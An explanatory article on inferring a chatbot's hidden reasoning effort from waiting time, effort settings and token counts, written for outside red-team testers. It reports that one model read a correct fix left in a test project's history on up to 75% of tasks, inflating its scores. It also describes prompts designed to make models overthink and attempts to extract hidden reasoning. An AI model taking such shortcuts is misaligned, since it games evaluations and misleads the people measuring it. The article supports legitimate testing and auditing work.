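# Inferring How Hard a Chatbot Reasoned from Response Time, Thinking Indicators and Repeated Answers

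## What does a chat window reveal about a model's reasoning, and what does it hide?

Many AI chatbots work through a question in writing before they answer it. In this text, the large language model behind the chatbot breaks the problem down, tries approaches and checks intermediate results. The company that runs the chatbot usually hides most or all of this text from users. Its length matters to anyone who wants to know why a model gave a bad answer, but a person with only a chat window has to estimate it from the signs visible there.

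Suppose a tester asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe to take together, and four seconds later it gives a confident answer that is dangerously wrong. The tester has only the question, the answer and the four-second delay to judge whether the model reasoned badly about the interaction or answered without reasoning. A higher reasoning setting might fix the problem if the model skipped the reasoning, but it may not help if the model reasoned at length and still recommended the combination.

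### From prompt to answer

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first reads the prompt, which includes the user's message, the conversation so far, any attached files and the provider's standing instructions. It can process these tokens in parallel, so reading is fast for the amount of text involved. It then generates the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Some engineering tricks let the model confirm a few tokens at once, but otherwise it has to finish the 500th token before it can start on the 501st.

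A reasoning model spends part of this generating stage on text that is not the answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines such a model as one that outputs an intermediate trace, working through the task step by step, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" to mean what people do. Where the provider does not show this text in full, it is called hidden reasoning, and its tokens are called reasoning tokens. The model produces them one by one like any others, so they take time, and providers bill for them as output. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. Because that range is so wide, a four-second gap gives at least some information about how much the model reasoned.

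OpenAI's recent models can write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, so a model may still have reasoning to do after its first word appears on the screen.

### What sets the amount of reasoning

Developers, and often chat users too, can choose an effort level (the requested effort), typically on a scale from "low" to "max". Anthropic explains in *Steering thinking*, its guide for developers who use its Claude models, that the service writes this value into the prompt. The model reads the setting much as it reads the question, and it must have learned in training how to respond to it.

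Raschka describes the basic training method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its R1 model. The model attempts mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, and training makes whatever led to a reward more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer and its format, not on the trace. Even so, the model learns to write out intermediate steps, backtrack and correct itself.

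Under that scheme length costs the model nothing. A developer who wants several effort levels can put a price on it, by adding an effort label to each training prompt and paying

reward = correctness − λ × (number of reasoning tokens),

where λ is large if the label reads "low" and close to zero if it reads "max". Take λ = 0.0001. An extra 3,000 tokens then cost 0.3, and they pay off only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. At λ = 0.00001 a gain of 3 points is enough. This is the bare form of the idea, and actual recipes vary. But it shows why an effort level does not translate into a fixed number of tokens: the model learns a tendency to stop sooner or later, depending on how much further reasoning seems likely to gain.

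Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The same level can also mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of reasoning at a given level from Claude Sonnet 5, because Anthropic calibrated the two differently. A provider may also override the request. *Reasoning*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides for users of its model-testing software, notes that one DeepSeek model currently runs low-effort requests at high effort. The effort a user requests is therefore a different quantity from the spent effort, which is the number of reasoning tokens the model generated for a particular answer.

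Much of the gap between them comes from adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason and for how long. Gemini models work this way by default, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, and so do current Claude models. Claude may answer a simple factual question without reasoning. Anthropic says that no effort level guarantees reasoning, not even "max", and that the amount per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows longer, which is relevant to a tester who builds up to a harmful request over many messages. Anthropic describes thinking as "always on" for some models, but this means that the user cannot switch the feature off, and those models may still give some answers without reasoning.

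UK AISI similarly warns that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models treat the effort setting as a ceiling, so they may generate no reasoning tokens on a prompt they classify as easy, even at a high setting. The tester who got the four-second answer therefore can't tell from the "High" setting whether the model reasoned. It may well have classified a question about two household medicines as easy, and that may be what went wrong.

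### Which model answered?

A chat service can also route a message to a different model from the one the tester expects. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it offered a fast model and a slower reasoning model under a single name, and a router chose between them for each question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the signals the router used: the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When OpenAI later made automatic switching optional, The Decoder reported that many users had found the arrangement opaque.

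By late 2026 paying ChatGPT users could pick a thinking level, but in some cases ChatGPT could still change the amount of thinking or the model automatically. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* mentions a setting for business customers that controls whether ChatGPT does additional thinking while the menu still shows "Instant". It also warns that ChatGPT may continue with another model after a user reaches a usage limit.

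Routing for safety reasons is a bigger problem for testers, because their questions are the kind that trigger it. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a trial in which sensitive or emotional messages could go to a reasoning model, one message at a time (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). An alarming question might therefore get more reasoning than an ordinary one. When Anthropic's automated filters catch a biology request that Claude Fable 5 should not handle, Anthropic instead re-routes it to Claude Opus 5, a weaker model that knows less about biology. Anthropic's apps show a notice of the switch and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it.

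Anthropic has not always been so open about its interventions. WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that the company had apologised for safeguards that changed some of Fable 5's answers without notice. They applied where Anthropic suspected distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Researchers had objected that hidden degradation could distort evaluations, and Anthropic agreed to replace it with a visible switch to another model. The objection seems right, because anyone who timed the altered answers would have taken them as evidence of how the model normally behaves.

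### The same answer from two sides

Developers usually reach a model through a programming interface, which lets their software send requests and receive a structured record in return. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's o4-mini a word problem about a ship and printed the resulting record in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*. It lists the model's exact version, including the date, and a total of 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning tokens. The visible answer accounted for the other 326, about a ninth of the total.

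A record like this would help the tester with the medicines a lot, because one number would show whether the model had reasoned before answering and roughly how much. The chat window offers less informative substitutes.

| | Programming interface | Chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact name, sometimes with a version date | Menu label, sometimes a notice after a switch |
| Requested effort | A parameter the developer sets | A menu level, or the service's own choice |
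| Spent effort | A count of reasoning tokens | Usually no count |
| Text of the reasoning | A summary, an encrypted copy or nothing | A summary or nothing |
| Timing | Whatever the developer's software logs | The wait, then the pace of the text as it appears |

Developers also need to read the record with care. OpenAI and Anthropic include reasoning tokens in the output total, whereas Google's sample record lists 297 thought tokens separately from 171 output tokens, so comparing output totals alone would understate how much Gemini wrote. OpenAI lets developers change the effort level mid-conversation, but the effort field in the response still shows the original setting. If a safety filter stops a request to Claude, the reply looks like a normal response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the developer has to check for a refusal code, which comes with the policy area concerned.

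A missing reasoning trace in the chat window is harder to interpret than a zero in the record. An older OpenAI help page for GPT-5.5 explains that when ChatGPT automatically switched a request from "Instant" to "Thinking", it did not always display a trace if the reasoning was brief. A four-second answer with no trace before it could have come from such a switch.

### Why providers hide the reasoning

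Neither side of the table includes the raw reasoning text. Wang and colleagues say it is withheld partly because reasoning traces are long and messy, full of abandoned attempts that can confuse a reader, and partly because they are commercially valuable, since a rival could use them to extract the model's behaviour or copy a proprietary way of working. OpenAI guards against such copying by removing stored reasoning from a conversation when a developer switches to another family of models, which it calls one of its "safeguards against distillation". In *Thinking*, Anthropic says it returns summaries, written by a separate model, to prevent misuse.

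Asking the chatbot to recite its hidden reasoning is unlikely to work. Anthropic blocks requests in its apps that try to extract its Fable model's reasoning, and its API has a refusal category for such attempts.

These arguments are about the content of the reasoning, though, and give little reason to hide its length, which all three companies report to developers. Chat windows presumably leave the length out because most people have no use for it.

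### Testing with only the chat window

In a red-team test, people try to make a model behave unsafely or unreliably in order to find its weaknesses. A developer's red team can consult internal logs. Outside testers, such as academics, journalists or worried users, often cannot, so a reader may reasonably ask why they do not use the programming interface instead.

Testers should sometimes use the programming interface, at least as a check, but they would then be testing a different product. The chat service adds its own instructions to the prompt and may add routing, memory and web search. Anthropic's automatic switch to another model, for instance, is on by default in its apps, while developers who use the programming interface have to set it up themselves. Its filters also examine everything the model reads, including stored memories, search results and files, so material that the tester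 never typed can trigger a block. A dangerous answer may appear in the app but not through the programming interface, or the reverse, and the public uses the app. Many investigations also start from a screenshot of an answer that somebody else received, and no later request can recover the token count for that reply.

A tester who sees only the chat window has four kinds of evidence. The first is the silent wait, the time from sending the message to the first visible word, which the tester can compare with the speed at which the model generates text. The second is thinking indicators, meaning anything the window shows about the reasoning: a timer, an effort label, or a summary that replaces the original reasoning. The third is repeatability, how often the same answer comes back when the tester asks the same question in several fresh conversations. The fourth is the text of the answer, which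 the tester can use along with the question to try to predict how many reasoning tokens came before it.

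## What does it mean to say that a model reasoned harder?

A tester who reports that a chatbot "reasoned harder" about one question than about another could mean any of four things. The tester may have chosen a higher effort setting (the requested effort), the model may have generated more reasoning tokens (the spent effort), or the reply may have taken longer (the elapsed time). Or the model may have done more useful computation, meaning processing that affects the answer, whether or not it appears as reasoning tokens.

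Computation can be useful in this sense even when its result is wrong. Suppose the chatbot in the medicines example recalled a false fact about one of the drugs and based its advice on it. That recall was useful computation because the advice would have been different without it.

The four often increase together, since a higher setting should produce more tokens, which take longer to generate and contain more of the work behind the answer. But any two of them can diverge, and a tester who measures one and reports the other will then be wrong.

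### The setting and the tokens

In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) found a clear mismatch between requested and spent effort while studying whether long instructions that cast a model as a particular kind of scientist improve its answers. Kassis ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at "low" effort and wanted to repeat part of the study at "high". The provider rejected that setting, so Kassis requested "minimal" instead, but Gemini still reasoned. It generated reasoning tokens in 536 of 586 queries on one set of hard multiple-choice questions. With a one-line instruction before the question, it used 592 reasoning tokens per question at "minimal" and 591 at "low".

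The instructions affected the amount of reasoning far more than the setting did. When Kassis added a profile of the relevant profession, typically about 2,500 words long, Gemini used 1,242 reasoning tokens per question at "minimal". Accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error. A provider could therefore change how much a model reasons by changing the instructions its chat service adds, without changing the menu. Kassis sent the requests through a gateway called OpenRouter, and the "minimal" setting could have lost its effect at the gateway, in Google's service or in the model itself.

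When set to "high", the same model can reason too much. In the guessing game of *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), it used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens for reasoning on a single call and reached its limit of 64,000 output tokens before finishing the visible answer. Raising the limit did not help, because the model reasoned for longer and used up the higher limit too.

Researchers disagree about what the effort setting does. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) gave six kinds of reasoning problem to two sizes of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. On arithmetic, the reasoning was about as long at "high" as at "low". Hu and Wang conclude that the setting is a ceiling, which permits more reasoning but does not cause it. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models and concluded nearly the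 opposite, that effort behaves like a multiplier on computation even on easy tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

The choice of problems probably explains much of this. Hu and Wang's sums involved two or three small numbers, which leave little to reason about, while Sun and colleagues used competition mathematics, graduate-level science and long programming tasks. Both descriptions could fit the same model. The GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on easy prompts, as UK AISI warns, but one of them cost Sun and colleagues about four and a half times as much at a very high setting as at "low" on programming tasks it solved at both settings.

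The same effort label means different amounts of reasoning in different models, partly because developers build their effort levels differently. Sun and colleagues explain that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions. Qwen3, a Chinese model, keeps to a budget because the software interrupts its reasoning. The makers of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, penalised it in training for exceeding a token budget on each problem.

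The same model can do different amounts of reasoning at the same documented level. Anthropic's documentation gives "high" as the default for Claude Sonnet 5. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran 30 competition mathematics problems five times each with "high" stated and five times each with the setting left out. The answers cost an average of 8.0 cents with the setting stated and 7.0 cents without it, although the prompts were identical. Claude got 139 and 137 of 150 right, respectively. The median costs were almost equal, so a few very long answers may account for the gap in average cost.

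### The setting, the tokens and the clock

Turning reasoning off can make a model slower. Sun and colleagues observed this in agents, which are models that work through a task in repeated steps, usually with tools. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls at "none" and 5.4 at "low", and cost 4.58 times as much at "none" as at "low". It apparently needed more attempts without reasoning. A chat service that searches the web or runs code could behave the same way, so a long wait at a fast setting does not necessarily mean that the model reasoned.

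The same number of reasoning tokens takes more or less time depending on how fast the service generates them. At 50 tokens per second, 2,000 reasoning tokens take 40 seconds, and at 200 per second they take 10. Converting waiting time into tokens therefore requires an estimate of the generation speed.

The content of the question may also affect response time and token count differently. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage. Adding the passage cut response time by about 12 per cent but did not clearly change the token counts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the reduction came mainly from models that do not reason by default, and the token estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 10 per cent.

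### More tokens, same answer

In the 17 models that reason by default, Akimitsu's irrelevant passage lowered accuracy from 67 to 55 per cent but left the number of reasoning tokens roughly unchanged. Someone who looked only at the token counts would have seen about the same effort and missed the drop in accuracy.

Extra tokens can also leave the outcome unchanged. Sun and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 5 at low and high effort on computer terminal tasks. On tasks that the model passed at both levels, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at low effort and 12.3 at high effort. The additional checks may still be useful as a safeguard against errors.

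A higher setting can also change the kind of work a model does. One of the programming tests accidentally left the correct fix in the project's stored history. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9 per cent of tasks at "low" and on 75.0 per cent at the highest setting tested. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at that setting fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent. Some of the apparent benefit of more reasoning therefore probably came from finding the answer.

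Even on average, whether more tokens go with better answers depends on the task. Across Akimitsu's 38 models, those that wrote more tokens tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.76. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises.) But across ten models in *CLASHarness* (2026), a test in which models operate a computer, those that reasoned more tended to succeed less, with a correlation of −0.70. Models had only 20 steps to finish each task, and some got caught in loops of reasoning when they should have been acting. Yet raising the effort level within a single model helped in five of the ten cases and clearly hurt in only one.

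Token counts are better at tracking how demanding a question is. In Hu and Wang's experiment, the kinds of problem that took people longest also drew the most reasoning tokens from the models, with a correlation of about 0.89 across the six kinds. Within arithmetic, the harder type of sum drew more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Hu and Wang describe critics who doubt that the count measures effort, either because models can reason at length about "2 + 2" or because the written steps may not represent the computation behind them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) treats the match with human reaction times as an observed regularity that does not require people and models to work in the same way, which seems the safer reading.

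### Deep-thinking tokens

Researchers who can see inside a model have tried to measure useful computation more directly. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines how the prediction of each token develops. A language model computes each prediction in a series of stages called layers; the larger gpt-oss model has 36. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues apply the same conversion after each earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there.

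A plain-language summary of *Think Deep, Not Just Long* compares the layers to the floors of a building. The prediction of an easy word is already fixed on the ground floor, while that of a difficult one keeps changing all the way up. To find out where a prediction settles, Chen and colleagues calculate the distance between the prediction at layer l and the final prediction:

D(l) = H((p_final + p_l) / 2) − ½ H(p_final) − ½ H(p_l).

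Here p_l is the set of probabilities at layer l, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out they are. D is zero when the two predictions match and grows as they diverge. A token settles at the first layer where D drops to 0.5 or below. A deep-thinking token is one that settles only in about the last 15 per cent of the layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of these tokens in the whole output, so it is 0.2 if 200 tokens out of 1,000 settle that late. Words like "and" often settle early, while the number after an equals sign tends to settle late.

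Chen and colleagues collected 25 answers to each question from eight model configurations, on four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions. They sorted the answers into five groups, by length or by deep-thinking ratio, and compared the groups' accuracy. For the larger gpt-oss model at medium effort, accuracy had an average correlation of −0.54 with output length and 0.83 with the deep-thinking ratio. Across all eight configurations, the averages were −0.59 for length and 0.69 for the ratio.

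Those figures are correlations between five group averages, which usually look much stronger than correlations between individual answers. The result for length also depends on the effort setting. At low effort, longer outputs from the same gpt-oss model went with higher accuracy on three of the four question sets. The result for the deep-thinking ratio depends on the threshold for D. In one test, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced the ratio's correlation with accuracy from 0.96 to 0.01.

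A correlation with accuracy does not directly measure effort. A student can work hard on an exam question and get it wrong, or remember the answer and get it right at once. In this study, measures of a model's confidence, which is different from effort, also correlated with accuracy, at up to 0.61 on average. A deep-thinking token does not take more processing than any other, because each token goes through every layer whether its prediction settles early or late.

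Chen and colleagues also used the deep-thinking ratio to pick out promising answers, and the first 50 tokens worked about as well as the full output, which averaged roughly 6,400 tokens. A signal available that early cannot be a total of the effort that went into the whole answer. The ratio may well reflect how a model is processing a problem, but the evidence doesn't show that it measures effort. Chat users also can't calculate it, because they don't have the predictions at the model's intermediate layers.

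### Reasoning without reasoning tokens

The layers run for every token, including the first token of the answer, so models can do useful computation before they write anything. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much they can do this way. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) The study, conducted for the AI safety group Redwood Research and its partners, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other subjects. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

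Ward and colleagues expressed the results on a human scale by estimating how long a person would need for each question with a calculator, pencil and paper. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate and found the length of task at which it succeeded half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. They also measured each question by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, had needed to solve it. By this measure, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that needed about 1,500 tokens. The human-time figure has doubled roughly every year since 2019, but the doubling time is uncertain and could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days.

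A model may therefore answer almost immediately a question that would take a person minutes, so elapsed time is a poor guide to useful computation. The three-minute figure is approximate because Ward and colleagues had measured human times for only some of the benchmarks and used estimates from a Claude model for many of the others. Some questions also tested factual recall, which takes little reasoning. But reasoning models don't usually have to answer at once, and doing so may have lowered their scores. Ward and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on what models could do without writing anything down, and do not claim that models usually reason this way.

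Recall can make an answer look more impressive than it is. In Moon's preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet at "low" effort solved two problems from a 2025 mathematics competition in about ten output tokens each, too few to include any hidden reasoning. The problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition took 755 and 1,627 tokens. Moon suspects that the model recalled the 2025 answers from its training. The chatbot's four-second reply about the medicines could also have come from memory, whether or not it was correct.

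A model can also reason in its visible reply. In pilot runs, Akimitsu noticed that GPT-5.5 often returned a bare answer after several hundred hidden tokens, even when the prompt asked for an explanation, while Claude Opus models used no hidden tokens and wrote out their steps in the reply. Akimitsu concluded that a count of hidden tokens shows whether a model uses a hidden channel, not whether it reasoned. A tester should therefore check the visible answer for reasoning steps before deciding that a model did not reason.

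### What an outside estimate can target

A chat user can often see the requested effort in the menu and can measure the elapsed time with a stopwatch, but cannot measure the useful computation. That would require finding out which parts of the processing affected the answer, by changing them and checking whether the answer changed too. This is difficult even for researchers with full access to the model.

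Spent effort is the best available target to estimate. It is a definite number, and testers can check estimates of it against the counts the API reports. It also affects things a chat user can observe, especially the length of the silent wait.

In the medicines case, the tester could conclude from a successful estimate that the model probably generated few or no reasoning tokens before it gave its advice. The tester still would not know why there were so few, or whether the model had considered the interaction between the drugs, since it might have done so without writing anything down. As Moon points out, even a reported count of zero can mean either that thinking was off or that the model had the option to reason and did not use it.

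## How can waiting time be turned into an estimate of hidden reasoning?

A chat user usually has to wait for all of a model's hidden reasoning before the answer begins. In the blog post *Gemini Hidden Reasoning*, a developer who suspected that Google's newer Gemini models had become slow to respond tested several models through the programming interface, asking each one five times for a story about a robot. Gemini 1.5 Flash began its reply after 0.47 seconds on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash after 9.76 seconds. The newer model was reasoning by default without showing it. With the reasoning switched off, its delay fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 seconds.

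The last comparison isolates the effect of reasoning because the model and the prompt stayed the same. More than nine seconds of the original wait therefore came from reasoning that the developer could not see.

More recent models show the same pattern across their effort levels. Two pages from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra* and *Claude Fable 5.1 vs K2-V2*, list how long each model took to begin its reply and how fast it generated tokens.

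| Effort level | GPT-6 Astra: wait | GPT-6 Astra: tokens per second | Claude Fable 5.1: wait | Claude Fable 5.1: tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 s | 49 | 2.8 s | 56 |
| Medium | 5.9 s | 46 | 14.4 s | 58 |
| High | 36.7 s | 48 | 19.4 s | 58 |
| Xhigh | 96.5 s | 47 | 75.9 s | 63 |
| Max | 200.4 s | 45 | 252.5 s | 70 |

GPT-6 Astra's wait grew 65-fold from the lowest level to the highest, while its speed hardly changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the speed figure includes reasoning tokens and covers the full duration of each request. A steady speed therefore means the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the time.

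### From seconds to tokens

A request goes through several stages before the model starts to generate anything. As *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) sets out, it may queue for free hardware, the service prepares the text, and the model reads the prompt. A chat user can't separate these stages, but doesn't need to. Everything that happens before the first reasoning token, including the message's trip across the internet, can go into a single quantity called the fixed delay. The rest of the silent wait is reasoning:

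W = D + R/v

W is the silent wait in seconds, D is the fixed delay, R is the number of reasoning tokens, and v is the generation speed in tokens per second. Generating R tokens at v tokens per second takes R/v seconds. Rearranging gives the estimate:

R = v × (W − D)

A model that generates tokens faster can still take longer to answer. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B needed less time per token than the larger Qwen2.5-72B on four mathematics questions, but it took longer to answer because it wrote much more.

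The straight-line relation between tokens and time can fit a commercial service well. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) timed requests to a small model hosted by Mistral and subtracted the network delay, which it estimated by pinging the server every second. Input and output token counts accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the remaining time. Each output token took 6.71 milliseconds, or about 149 tokens per second. Each input token took only 0.018 milliseconds, so the model could process about 370 input tokens in the time it took to generate one output token, and the length of an ordinary question therefore barely affects the wait.

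Artificial Analysis used to apply the same relation in reverse, estimating each model's wait from the model's average number of reasoning tokens and its speed. In November 2026 it began timing the wait on every request instead. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, it still calculates a model's time on a benchmark task by dividing tokens by speed.

### What has to be true for the estimate to work

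Unlike Artificial Analysis, a chat user doesn't know the token counts or the speed, so they have to make several assumptions to estimate the token count from the waiting time.

The formula works only if the model spends the whole wait, apart from the fixed delay, generating reasoning in a single sequence. If the service searches the web or runs a safety check before the answer appears, the formula counts those seconds as tokens. If the service runs several lines of reasoning in parallel, it generates more tokens than the formula gives, because the user waits only for the slowest line.

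The waiting time includes all of the hidden reasoning only if the model finishes reasoning before it starts to answer and the tester stops the clock when the answer starts. In the Gemini experiment, the first text arrived sooner when the developer asked the service to include the model's thoughts, because the thoughts were then the first text. A tester who stops the clock when a summary of the reasoning appears will also measure too short a time.

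The fixed delay must be the same for the test prompt as for the prompts the tester used to measure it. This is a reasonable assumption for two short questions but a poor one if only one comes with a long document.

Finally, the model must generate hidden text at the same speed as visible text. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) writes the time per output token as

d + eB + fBx,

where B is the number of requests that the hardware processes together, x is the length of the prompt, and d, e and f are constants for the system. The speed therefore depends on how busy the service is. Within one reply the prompt is the same for the reasoning as for the answer, and the load has little time to change, so the assumption is better for a single reply than for two replies sent hours apart. The kind of text may matter too. Artificial Analysis varies its test prompts partly because some engineering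 shortcuts speed up certain types of output more than others, and rough working notes may well run at a different speed from a polished answer.

### Calibrating the fixed delay and the speed

To estimate D, the tester sends a trivial prompt with reasoning off, or at the lowest setting available, and times the wait for the first word. Epoch AI, a research group, did this with developer access when it studied how OpenAI and Anthropic models handle long prompts. It turned reasoning off, told each model to respond immediately with "OK", and checked that the reply had used no reasoning tokens. It also shuffled short and long prompts so that a busy period would not affect only one length.

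For a very short prompt, Epoch AI's fitted curves give a delay of about 0.5 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.8 for Claude Opus 5. These figures are extrapolated from prompts of about 50,000 tokens or more, and a chat app may well add its own delay. A document of 100,000 tokens would add roughly 0.6 to 2 seconds, depending on the model, so a tester asking about a document that long should calibrate with the document attached and a trivial instruction after it.

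The median of several trials is a better measure than a single trial or the mean, because queues and congestion can make a reply much later than usual but never much earlier. In the Gemini post, GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, had an average delay of 1.69 seconds over five runs with a standard deviation of 2.29 seconds, so at least one run must have been very slow.

Chat windows do not always let the user turn reasoning off, but a little reasoning on a trivial prompt adds little to the wait. *GPT-5 is very slow compared to 4.1 (Responses API)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes one user's measurements of GPT-5-mini at the "minimal" setting, where it may use as few as eight reasoning tokens. Over ten trials, the first token arrived after 1.07 seconds on average, and the visible text then streamed at 90 tokens per second. At that speed, eight reasoning tokens would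 take less than a tenth of a second.

The tester also gets v from the visible stream, by timing the answer from its first word to its last and dividing the number of tokens by the seconds. English text averages about four tokens for every three words, so a 600-word answer contains roughly 800 tokens, and if it takes ten seconds to appear, v is about 80 tokens per second. The clock has to start at the first word. When the forum user divided by the duration of the whole call instead, GPT-5-mini's speed came out at 84 tokens per second rather than 90. The answer should also be long, because some services send text in bursts. Gemini 2.5 Flash delivered its story in blocks of about 220 characters, roughly three per second, so timing a single sentence would not give a meaningful speed.

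To measure the model's speed, it is best to time its answer to the test prompt, since the model wrote that answer seconds after the hidden reasoning and under much the same load. This fails when the answer is short. *GPT-5 reasoning time vs response time*, another thread on the same forum, describes a call to GPT-5 that took 84 seconds and produced 3,584 reasoning tokens, followed by ten tokens of text. The true speed was about 43 tokens per second, but ten tokens are too few to measure it. Using GPT-5-mini's 90 tokens per second would have given an estimate of about 7,500 reasoning tokens, about twice the real number. In such cases, the tester should ask the same model for a long, plain piece of text just before or after the test and time that instead.

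Once the tester has D and v, they send the test prompt in a fresh conversation and time the silent wait. A screen recording helps because its frames show when the prompt was sent and when the first and last words appeared.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that trivial prompts give a fixed delay of 1.5 seconds, that the visible text streams at 80 tokens per second, and that the first word of the test answer appears after 30 seconds. The estimate is

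R = 80 × (30 − 1.5) = 2,280 reasoning tokens.

The four-digit figure looks more precise than it is. If the tester knows only that the speed was between 50 and 150 tokens per second, the same wait gives anything from 50 × 28.5 = 1,425 tokens to 150 × 28.5 = 4,275. Because R is proportional to v, the estimate varies by the same factor of three as the speed. Such a wide range of speeds is plausible because a provider can sell the same model at more than one speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times its usual speed.

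An error in the fixed delay, D, affects the estimate much less here. Each second of error shifts it by v tokens, in this case 80. If the true delay was 4 seconds instead of 1.5, the estimate falls by 9 per cent, from 2,280 tokens to 2,080.

For short waits, the fixed delay becomes the main problem. The chatbot in the medicines case took four seconds to answer. With the same D and v, the formula gives 80 × 2.5 = 200 reasoning tokens, but it gives 40 if the delay was 3.5 seconds and none if it was four. The same problem affects the "low" row in the table above. Epoch AI's curve for GPT-6 Astra puts the delay at about 1.5 seconds for a short prompt and 3.6 seconds for one of 100,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis' average wait of 3.1 seconds, from a mixture of short and long prompts, falls inside that range, so nobody could tell from timing alone whether GPT-6 Astra had reasoned at all at that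 level.

However, a short wait does limit how much reasoning could have come before the answer. A model that generates at most 150 tokens per second can't produce more than 600 in four seconds, even with no fixed delay. The tester with the medicines therefore can't tell whether the model did no reasoning or a few hundred tokens of it, but can rule out several thousand, unless the service was running far faster than expected.

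### Why a comparison is safer than a count

Suppose a tester sends two prompts, A and B, one right after the other, and the service runs at the same speed for both. Dividing one estimate by the other gives

R_A / R_B = (W_A − D) / (W_B − D).

Because the speed v cancels out, the tester can tell how many times more the model reasoned about A than about B without counting words or timing the stream to find v.

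The speed may change between the two prompts. In the worst case, the service ran at its slowest for A and its fastest for B. Even then, the model used more reasoning tokens on A if the ratio of A's wait to B's, after subtracting the delay from each, is larger than the ratio of the fastest speed to the slowest. If speeds range from 50 to 150 tokens per second, A's remaining wait must be more than three times B's.

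If A is the 30-second wait from the example and B took 6 seconds, the ratio is 28.5 to 4.5, or about 6.3. Even in the worst case, the model generated at least 1,425 tokens for A and at most 675 for B, so it generated more for A. If B took 12 seconds, the ratio is only 2.7. The model could have generated up to 1,575 tokens for B, which is more than the minimum for A, so the tester can't claim a difference without knowing the speed more precisely.

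*From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026), which studies prompts that make models write far more than they need to, reports that one such prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average output from 4,445 tokens to 21,866 and the time per query from 76 seconds to 442. A tester who calculated tokens per second from the shorter replies and multiplied by the longer time would have estimated about 25,900 tokens. That is about 18 per cent too high, but the tester would have been right to conclude that the model wrote several times as much.

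With GPT-5-Nano, the output rose by only 19 per cent, from 7,107 tokens to 8,478, while the average time fell from 94 seconds to 87. The same procedure would have given about 6,600 tokens for the longer replies. That error, 22 per cent, is about the same size as before, but this time it makes the longer replies appear shorter. Estimates with errors of this size can support a claim that one reply is much longer than another, but not that it is slightly longer, and they cannot justify a token count to four digits.

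### Reading output length over the internet

The idea of inferring a model's output from its response time comes from computer security, where researchers treat timing as a possible leak. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, December 2024) demonstrated it on GPT-4o running on OpenAI's servers. The researchers imagined an eavesdropper on the encrypted traffic between a user and an application who can see when a request goes out and when the reply comes back, but can't read either.

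The application in their test sorts texts into two categories and explains each decision. Models tend to write longer explanations for one category than for the other, so the length of a reply hints at its content. For each task, Zhang and colleagues collected 200 replies, 100 per category, and found the length that best separated the two, adjusting for input length. To convert response time into length, they sent their own requests every minute and measured the delay before the first token and the time per token after it, which are D and 1/v in the formula above. They took the median of five measurements within a five-minute window to keep single slow replies from distorting the result.

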